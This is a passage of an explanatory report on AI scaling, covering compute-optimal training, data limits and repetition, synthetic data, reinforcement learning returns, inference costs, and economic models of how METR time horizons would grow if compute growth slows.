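Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers fit the other constants to their data. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must trade model size against data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that one pair of *N* and *D* gives the lowest predicted loss for that amount of compute. Training with that pair is called compute-optimal.

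The gains can look small. For example, suppose *E* is 1.7, both exponents are 0.3, and the second and third terms are 0.1 each for the current model, for a loss of 1.9. With ten times the compute, the developer makes both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times as large. Each of the two terms shrinks by a factor of 1.41, and the loss falls to 1.84. Another tenfold increase in compute brings it to 1.80. The probability the model typically gives to the right token rises from 15.0% to 15.9% and then to 16.5%.

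With these exponents, every hundredfold increase in compute halves the removable part of the loss. Such an increase takes 2.9 years if compute grows fivefold a year and almost 14 years if it grows 1.4-fold a year.

Models have become far more useful as their loss fell, but nobody can tell from a predicted loss of 1.84 whether a model will be able to, say, fix a bug in a large program. The formula also assumes that new data resembles the old. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* asked what a model still learns from extra text if developers used the best text first. Another answered that the world contains a huge number of individually rare things. A model that has seen trillions of tokens still has a weak grasp of things that appear once in a hundred billion, and more text helps it learn them, even if the text contains no new ideas. That would explain why loss keeps falling so smoothly, and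 why the improvement might be hard to notice.

### How much text training needs

The compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter was about 20 in the Chinchilla experiments, at 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta found about 40 for Llama 3.1 405B, at 4 × 10²⁵. If the ratio is *r* and the training compute *C*, then

*D* = √(*r* × *C* / 6)

so a hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as much data.

Sparse models need more training tokens for the same compute. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, divides much of its network into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Only the parameters in use, called active parameters, add to the training compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compared models at five compute budgets. As sparsity increased, the best achievable loss fell at every budget, and the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones.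 With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute to process, so using the same total compute means training on more tokens.

Nesov puts the increase at about threefold for a model that uses one expert in eight and sixfold for one that uses one in 32, as DeepSeek-V3 roughly does. His figures appear to come from *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025). The table applies each ratio to his 2026 and 2028 training systems:

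| Model design | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens for 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Tokens for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla's ratio | 20 | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| Dense, Llama 3's ratio | 40 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| One expert in 8 active | 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| One expert in 32 active | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

For comparison, Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before filtering, most of them junk. Nesov's 2028 model would therefore need nearly six times as much text as the whole archive. The estimate of 1,400 trillion tokens assumes that both Llama's ratio and the sixfold multiple still hold at more than a thousand times Llama's compute, and nobody has publicly tested that.

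### Repeating data

Developers can train on the same text several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that about four epochs do almost as well as the same amount of fresh text. Their results, as *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes them, show worthwhile gains up to about 16 epochs and none after 40. They modeled this by letting the value of repeated tokens decay exponentially:

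effective data = *U* × [1 + *R*\* × (1 − *e*^(−*R*/*R*\*))]

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* the number of passes after the first one, and *R*\* a fitted constant. If *R*\* is 15 (again an illustrative value), training for four epochs is equivalent to having 3.7 times as much unique data, 16 epochs to 10.5 times and 40 epochs to 14.9 times. More epochs can't raise this multiple above 16.

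Nesov considered training the 2028 model on 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times and thought it would probably not work that well. By the formula above, the repeated tokens would be equivalent to 970 trillion fresh ones, about 30% less than the model would need.

Newer experiments are less encouraging about heavy repetition. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models of 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens and found that too many epochs made the loss rise, because the models began to memorize their data. The 2023 formula can't produce such a rise, and Muennighoff and colleagues had left out most of the runs where it happened. An extrapolation in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) suggests that four epochs are right only for models of about 3 billion parameters, and that models should repeat their data less if they are larger or have more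 tokens per parameter, both of which are true of frontier models.

But a developer with spare compute can also enlarge the model or use stronger regularization, which discourages memorizing. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats these as choices to tune together with the number of epochs. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) replaces the Chinchilla formula with one that accounts for memorizing, and concludes that developers should use smaller datasets and more epochs when data is expensive. Repeating high-quality text can also work better than adding low-quality text. In one of the 2023 experiments, a model did better when trained on two passes through the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia than when trained on the whole dataset.

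One reader of Nesov's post suspected that very large datasets already contain redundant material. Twenty explanations of the same equation teach a model little more than ten do, so repeating a dataset of 40 trillion tokens might stop helping after fewer epochs than it did with the much smaller datasets in the 2023 experiments. The extrapolation for larger models also suggests fewer useful epochs, but neither it nor the reader's argument is a measurement at frontier scale.

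### Two estimates of the data limit

In a more optimistic 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text without duplicates. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion if developers are limited to existing collections, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data. Using all 500 trillion would provide 30 times as much data as the largest known dataset of the time and allow a model 30 times as large. Training it would take 900 times the compute, or 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it would reach that limit in about five years.

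Epoch then added images and video. The internet holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which come to about 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. Audio adds perhaps 50 to 100 trillion. After allowing for filtering, growth of the web and several passes over the data, Epoch estimated 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

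The top of that range is optimistic. Epoch illustrates it by starting with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. It doubles the total to allow for growth by 2030, keeps the best 20%, and treats each of ten training passes over the data as worth as much as the first. It also assumes that a model learns as much from a token of video as from a token of text. Epoch says there is too little research to know whether training on images and video improves a model's language abilities.

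Epoch and Nesov disagree mostly because they assume different numbers of tokens per parameter. Epoch used Chinchilla's 20 and Nesov used 240, which makes the largest compute-optimal run on a given amount of data 12 times smaller. With Nesov's ratio, Epoch's range would become roughly 4 × 10²⁷ to 10³¹ FLOP, and at the low end the data limit would affect models being trained now.

But sparse models also get more out of their compute. Nesov estimates that using one expert in about 30 makes each operation six times as effective as in a dense model, and also raises the need for data sixfold. If so, sparse and dense models are equally good when they run out of text, but the sparse model gets there with a sixth of the compute. The data limit then looks more like a point after which the advantage of sparse models fades than a fault in them.

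Nesov's 2026 estimates also make the data shortage look less severe. He now assumes 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text, and splits any shortfall evenly between extra epochs and a larger model. The model he projects for 2028 then needs only about two epochs, and the one for 2031 about four. Such a model can use the compute, but benefits less than a scaling law for fresh data would predict. He guesses that the shortfall reduces the gain in effective compute between his 2026 and 2028 models from about 30-fold to 20-fold.

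### Turning compute into data

Models can also write training data. Epoch argues that this can work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem and keep those that pass the tests.

Epoch also estimated how much compute synthetic data might require. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current best one. If the current model reasons step by step and so uses ten times as much compute on each answer, its answers are about as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. Generating the whole dataset this way takes about as much compute as training on it, so synthetic data would double the compute needed. While compute grows fivefold a year, that adds a modest delay of about five months. At 1.4-fold growth, the delay is two years.

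Epoch called the estimate speculative, and at the time nobody had shown that the method worked for pretraining a frontier model. Errors can build up when models learn from other models' output, and more checking stops helping where the checks are unreliable. Synthetic data has since become a common alternative to repeating existing text when good text in a field is scarce. The case for using it is strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and much weaker in history or legal judgment.

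### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

The reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since late 2024 also relies on checkable answers. A program marks each of the model's attempts right or wrong, so no human has to write out a solution.

Returns to this kind of training follow a different curve from pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems solved with an S-curve, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, writes as

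*r* = *r*₀ + (*A* − *r*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

The model's score starts at *r*₀ and can never exceed the ceiling *A*. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model that starts at 30% with a ceiling of 70% and *B* equal to 1 scores 34% at a tenth of *C*mid, 50% at *C*mid, 66% at ten times *C*mid and just under 70% at a hundred times. Beyond *C*mid, the first tenfold increase in compute adds 16 percentage points and the second adds three.

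The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. If these were H100s at 40% utilization, the whole study took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. They found that a larger sparse model matched a dense 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. A better pretrained model gets more out of reinforcement learning, so the two stages aren't really separate ways to progress.

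The ceiling applies to one model, one training method and one kind of problem. A developer who reaches it can collect harder problems or start from a better model. How fast developers can do that depends on research and labor as much as on compute.

### New abilities or better aim?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) questioned whether reinforcement learning gives models new reasoning abilities at all. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each one many attempts at every problem. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models solved more when given enough attempts, and they could already produce the trained models' solutions. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

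This can happen because a model that solves a problem with probability *p* solves it at least once in *k* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

On a hypothetical test of two problems, a base model solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%, but with a thousand attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both and the trained model solves only the first.

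The base models overtook the trained ones between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Variants of the training method barely moved that point, and longer training lowered it. Nesov argued that if that point marks a real upper bound, reinforcement learning can't improve a model much, since base models fail at many important tasks even in 400 attempts. He also cited an experiment in which 1,000 worked examples were enough to bring an ordinary model close to the level of models trained with reinforcement learning, as one would expect if training mostly brings out existing ability.

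*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed test, gave mixed results. It trained two models, of 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts. On most benchmarks, especially in mathematics, the results followed the same pattern as in the 2025 study. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the 14-billion-parameter model could rarely solve at first, training raised its score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of change on one programming benchmark.

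They also sorted the solutions by strategy. The base model's 16 answers to each question used 3.24 different strategies on average, and the trained model's 16 used 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16. On one question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used a faster search method in 11 of its 16 answers. Sixteen answers are a small sample, so the base model may well use the faster method too, but rarely.

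Cheng and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which longer training widened the range of problems a model could solve. These experiments were all far smaller than commercial training runs, so they don't settle the doubt for frontier models.

It may matter less than Nesov feared, because making a model more reliable can amount to a new ability on long tasks. On a task with 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it finishes nine times in ten. Training that only made each step more reliable would seem to make the model merely more consistent on short benchmark problems, but it would also let the model regularly complete long tasks that it almost never finished before.

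### Ord's argument about inference

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that the gains since 2024 came mostly from letting models think longer, which makes each answer more expensive. His *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) compares two of Anthropic's models. It assumes that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model, from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the base model, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the base model fell below it. He counted that gap as the gain from training and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

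| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. A company pays for those tokens every time somebody uses the model, whereas training is a one-time cost.

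A few weeks later, Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated how much reinforcement learning it takes to get the same gain. On OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, a hundredfold increase in thinking raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A chart for the next model, o3, fits this estimate fairly well, as the score rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

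Ord then converted this into GPT generations, each with about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times more thinking gives the same benefit as 100 times more training, so he concluded that an improvement similar to one GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

Such poor returns didn't matter at first, because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase, from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, raises total training compute by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the next multiplies it by nearly ten. xAI's launch presentation suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025. Ord thought other companies weren't far behind and expected perhaps one more tenfold increase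 that would add little to the total.

Longer thinking is the remaining option, but Ord doubts that customers will pay for much of it. Someone who pays about $1 a day for a subscription would have to pay $1,000 a day for a thousand times as much thinking, unless the cost per token fell.

In later discussions he said he expected an appreciable slowing from 2027 on, but only a little in 2026, because developers still had some reinforcement learning to scale and a lot of new computing capacity was about to arrive. He claims that compute will contribute less to progress, perhaps half as much as before GPT-4. Better methods, or AI that speeds up research, could still make up for the loss.

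### Replies to Ord

A reply by Epoch AI's staff, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer answers but disputes that the added cost lasts. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the same range that Gundlach and colleagues found. Costs fall because smaller models learn from larger ones, models learn to reason more briefly, and serving software and chips improve.

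At that pace, a thousandfold increase in thinking becomes affordable after three to four years. The wait would delay the benefits but not rule them out, though some of the fall in cost may depend on growing compute for experiments.

Epoch acknowledges weaknesses in the 5- to 10-fold figure. Small models trained on a larger model's answers tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work, and a model can probably be too small to be a capable agent at all. Gundlach and colleagues also note that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models, which is close to Ord's point. The price of a given level of ability can fall quickly even as the best models get more expensive. In another 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expects this pattern if chips run short, with higher prices for frontier models and smaller models soon catching up.

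Epoch also considers Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning too uncertain to support strong conclusions. OpenAI removed the numbers from one axis of the o1 charts, and Ord read his slopes off a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to be efficient while this stage was such a small share of the cost. In the study that fitted S-curves, the best training method improved more than twice as fast with compute as a common older one. If OpenAI has doubled its slope too, the 10,000-fold increase becomes 100-fold and the million-fold increase 1,000-fold. Those increases would still be expensive, but no longer absurd. The study used far less compute than o1, though, so it shows only that the slope can change.

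Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to the way Ord counts costs. A model uses more tokens on a ten-hour job than on a one-hour job, just as a person would charge more for the longer job. If both jobs cost 3% of what a person would charge, the increase is sustainable. It becomes a problem only when the model's cost rises as a share of the human cost, and Redwood Research suspects that such rises explain little of the progress in 2025. Its charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they are not evidence for this suspicion.

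Ord agrees with the principle, pointing out in a separate essay that if models each year completed tasks three times as long at three times the cost, they would stay as competitive with people as before. The dispute is therefore about whether costs have grown faster than the length of tasks. Companies could settle it from their own records, but outsiders have little evidence.

### What released models add

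Commercial models provide a rough check on all this. Their benchmark scores are measurements, but their training compute is mostly an outside estimate.

| Model | Measured or observed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | disappointing reception, especially for coding | estimated at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | not clearly better than rivals that probably used less compute | estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
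| GPT-5 (August 2025) | better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search | estimated to be less than GPT-4.5's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 164 on Epoch's capabilities index | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 166 on the same index | unknown |

GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times GPT-4's training compute, and its reception is evidence that a tenfold increase in pretraining was no longer enough to win customers by itself. The reception doesn't show that scaling had stopped working, as many people concluded. GPT-4.5's loss may have fallen exactly as the scaling law predicts, because a tenfold increase in compute should lower loss only slightly. The model also lacked the reasoning training that was making smaller models much better at code.

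Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that before September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on later stages. New methods then made tripling the compute for later stages at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining, and a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and applied these methods to a model smaller than GPT-4.5, because doing the same with one as large would have taken too long.

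A lack of chips contributed. Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, Transformer reports. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up around half of them for three months. Josh You didn't expect anyone to do a run that large before 2027.

Epoch's account is hard to reconcile with Ord's. If a hundredfold increase in pretraining is equivalent to a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, as Ord estimates, then tripling pretraining is equivalent to a 27-fold increase in reinforcement learning, whereas Epoch's figure is threefold. Epoch's figure describes the first, easiest gains and includes the benefit of longer answers, while Ord extrapolates to later gains. Both could be right about their own period, in which case returns to reinforcement learning have already fallen a long way. But Epoch calls its numbers rough, and they vary with the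 benchmark.

They agree that the period when developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little compute had to end. By one estimate, compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining within eight months, and after that it could grow only as fast as a developer's total training compute. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

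The amount of compute used to pretrain Anthropic's Mythos 5 is not publicly known. Nesov guesses that it was about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the size of the data centers available at the time. For some closed models, such as Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute improves scores, because deriving them requires assuming that it does.

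Measured capability kept rising, and the newest models stayed on the trend that Epoch AI's index has followed since the first reasoning models. Progress has been uneven across subjects. According to Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1. Reinforcement learning should help most in mathematics, because a program can check the answers.

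None of this contradicts Ord, who expected progress to slow from 2027. Steadily rising benchmark scores in 2027 would not refute him by themselves, since a developer can keep a score rising for a while by spending more on inference. A fair test would track the cost per completed task as well as the score.

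## Economic models of capability growth when compute slows

Scaling experiments measure what a developer gains from one larger training run, but not how fast models would improve if all of the developer's compute grew more slowly. Much of the progress comes from better methods, and researchers need compute to find those too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines both effects in one economic model. If the model is right, capability growth slows in proportion to compute growth, and better methods don't offset the slowdown because researchers also find them more slowly.

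### METR's time-horizon trend

The model explains the growth of time horizons as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best AI models, meaning the length of task they complete half the time, doubled about every seven months.

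Growth has since sped up. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks. Using those estimates, *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. It also reports that METR's November update, which has much longer and more open-ended tasks, still shows exponential growth in some capabilities.

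A company can't necessarily hand its ten-hour jobs to a model with a ten-hour horizon. METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that top engineers would have finished faster than the people it timed. The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that a systematic error could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time estimate could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and only METR's own data could show whether it did.

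### From compute to time horizon

The derivation is easiest with logarithmic growth rates. Fourfold growth a year is a rate of ln 4, or 1.39, and twofold growth is ln 2, or 0.69. If a developer's compute used to quadruple every year and now doubles, its growth rate has halved.

Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that the horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* times an algorithmic multiplier *A*:

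*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

It follows that

growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. They don't assume that γ is constant but infer it. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which would be an odd coincidence if γ had been drifting.

For the growth of *A*, they use a standard economic model of research:

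d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*E* is experimental compute. The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments speed up research, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by *A* gives

growth of *A* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β

If *E* stopped growing, *A* would keep rising for a while and its growth rate would sink. If *E* grows steadily, the growth of *A* settles at the rate where the two effects cancel:

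growth of *A* = (λ / β) × growth of *E*

The last step assumes that developers split their R&D compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so *C* and *E* both grow as fast as the total. Then

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Everything in front of the last term is constant, so horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

The most important assumption is that compute, not labor, limits research. The equation for *A* has no term for researchers, whether human or AI, so the model rules out by assumption a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and claim validity only until such a process begins.

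Accounting for growth in human researchers changes the result little. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, they calculate that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45%, rather than the 50% that strict proportionality implies. They give labor two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third, citing Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which appears to give compute the two-thirds. With the weights swapped, the cut is about 47%.

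The remaining, less contentious assumptions are that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately to slower compute growth and that γ keeps its past value at horizons far longer than any in the data.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because each family comes in several sizes trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR does, and estimated the others from benchmark scores.

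If γ is constant, a plot of horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should show parallel straight lines, one for each combination of family and benchmark. A single slope fitted to all 30 points explained most of the variation within these groups, with an R² of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit). The lines flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, according to the Chinchilla formula. This raised R² to 0.949, but some flattening remained.

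The fitted exponent γ is 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. Together with METR's trend, this exponent implies that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 3.5 each year, though the 95% interval is wide, from 1.9 to 37.

The relationship holds over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from two model families released before reasoning models became common. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this evidence decisive. It also tests only half of the theory. The whole result depends on whether finding better methods requires more compute, and models that share the same methods can't show that.

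### How long the delays would be

The illustrative table below applies the proportional rule to two starting doubling times, the seven months of 2019–2025 and the more recent four months. It assumes that compute has been growing fourfold a year.

| Yearly growth in R&D compute | Doubling time, starting from 7 months | Doubling time, starting from 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 7 months | 4 months |
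| 2.5-fold | 11 months | 6 months |
| 2-fold | 14 months | 8 months |
| 1.4-fold | 29 months | 16 months |

In the bottom row, spending has levelled off and only better chips add compute. Getting from a horizon of one working day to one working month takes 4.4 doublings. These would take about two and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and more than ten years if it doubles every 29 months.

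For their own projection, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For later years, they used the company's forecasts of compute spending through 2030, reported by The Information in September 2025, and assumed that spending would keep growing at the final year's rate after that. In this projection, compute stays near its trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute stayed on trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

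The delay is longer at 80% reliability because models reach any given horizon later than at 50%, so more of the wait falls in the slow period. A one-week horizon at 50% comes sooner and is delayed by only two years. But allowing for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data increases that delay to seven years. Whether returns to compute are constant or slowly declining therefore matters as much as the slowdown, and there are too few data points at the top of the graph to tell which is right.

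### Faster horizons without faster compute

Since Whitfill and colleagues made their projection, OpenAI has promised to buy about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade, roughly double the $350 billion in the headline of the news report they used. If OpenAI can pay, the slowdown will start later than projected. That would mean the projection underestimated OpenAI's budget, but it wouldn't be evidence against the theory.

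The acceleration since 2024 is harder to reconcile with the model. Under the proportional rule, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four requires compute to grow 11-fold a year instead of fourfold. No series of compute data shows growth close to that rate, so at least one assumption must be wrong.

Measurement could explain part of the mismatch. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Models can therefore extend their horizons from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that crossed the easy stretch in 2024 seemed to improve faster than they did. But leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and their horizons kept growing quickly.

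A better explanation for 2024 and 2025 is that γ rose. Developers learned to train models to reason, starting with a tiny amount of reinforcement learning, and got longer horizons from each unit of training compute. Models also began to use far more compute while answering, which the equations leave out. *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute. If so, the gain would be a one-time increase, after which horizons would follow compute again. No clear sign of this slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when METR's latest results were published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

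The model might also fit real work better than it fits tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that OpenAI's horizon on tasks inside the company, measured at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR-style extrapolations predicted. METR's update also supports this. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. If horizons for messy work have lengthened at roughly the old pace, compute growth might explain them after all, but four months of data from one company are not enough to tell.

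Since late 2025, the assumption about labor has also looked doubtful, because AI models now do a noticeable part of the research. This directly affects how much a compute slowdown would hold back AI progress.

### How much algorithmic progress needs more compute

Slower compute growth can hold back algorithmic progress by limiting how many experiments researchers can run, which is the effect Whitfill and colleagues model. It can also make researchers' discoveries less valuable, because some methods help only in large training runs.

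*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the second effect has been large in pretraining. It estimated that better methods had made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023. Two changes accounted for a factor of 1,309: the switch from LSTMs (an older type of neural network) to transformers (the type behind today's language models), and the adoption of Chinchilla's balance between model size and data. Both help more in larger training runs, so a small run would have gained much less. On a logarithmic scale, they make up 88% of the total gain, and all other changes contributed a factor of 2.6.

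This result extrapolates from smaller experiments and covers only pretraining up to 2023. The methods behind reasoning models came later, and nobody has measured how their benefit varies with scale.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate what scale dependence could mean. In the usual model, capability is *A* × *T*, where *T* is training compute, so better algorithms help at any scale. Their extreme alternative is

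capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here, better algorithms help only up to the level that the available compute can support. Once *A* exceeds *T*, further algorithmic discoveries add nothing until compute catches up.

They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers kept buying more chips. If compute stopped growing, those researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more from small runs, as university laboratories already do. Past data can't show how well that would work, because the industry has never had to try it.

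Even the overall speed of algorithmic progress is in dispute. For pretraining alone, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected are 1.5-fold a year at small scale, 2.5-fold at frontier scale, and threefold from an older method that ignores scale. For all stages of training, they are 3.5-fold and tenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives a range of three- to sixfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies threefold progress in pretraining by a further threefold from later stages, which is an informal estimate from Anthropic. Some of these figures could change if the gains from new methods depend on scale. The sixfold figure in DeepMind's range comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which assumes that new methods help equally at every scale and leaves the alternative to future work.

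The next table shows how much this dispute matters. In it, compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic progress starts at 3.5-fold a year, and the part of algorithmic progress that depends on compute slows by the same proportion as compute growth.

| Share of algorithmic progress that depends on compute growth | Horizon growth, compared with before | Doubling time, starting from 7 months |
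|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 12 months |
| half | 42% | 17 months |
| 88% | 29% | 24 months |
| all | 24% | 29 months |

Even in the top row, progress slows by two-fifths, because training compute contributes to it directly. Evidence from pretraining makes a share of half or more seem likely, but it is weak evidence for the methods developers use now.

### How quickly research would slow

Whitfill and colleagues leave out the transition to slower growth because it takes only months when compute is growing fast. The transition takes longer when compute growth slows. Researchers keep all their chips and can run as many experiments as the year before. Their progress slows only because new ideas get harder to find and the number of experiments no longer grows fast enough to compensate.

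Their equations give a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose compute growth drops suddenly from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year. If λ is 1, so that twice the experimental compute brings twice the progress, algorithmic progress takes about 14 months to fall to half its old rate. If λ is 0.5, it takes more than two years. Horizon growth would drop immediately to 60% of its old rate, because training runs would grow more slowly, and then fall toward 24% over several years. Customers would notice the slowdown even later, since new models take months to train and release.

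*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how countries could verify limits on AI development, uses a different equation. There, the pace of progress depends on the amount of research compute, not on how fast it grows:

pace = research productivity × (research compute)^0.5

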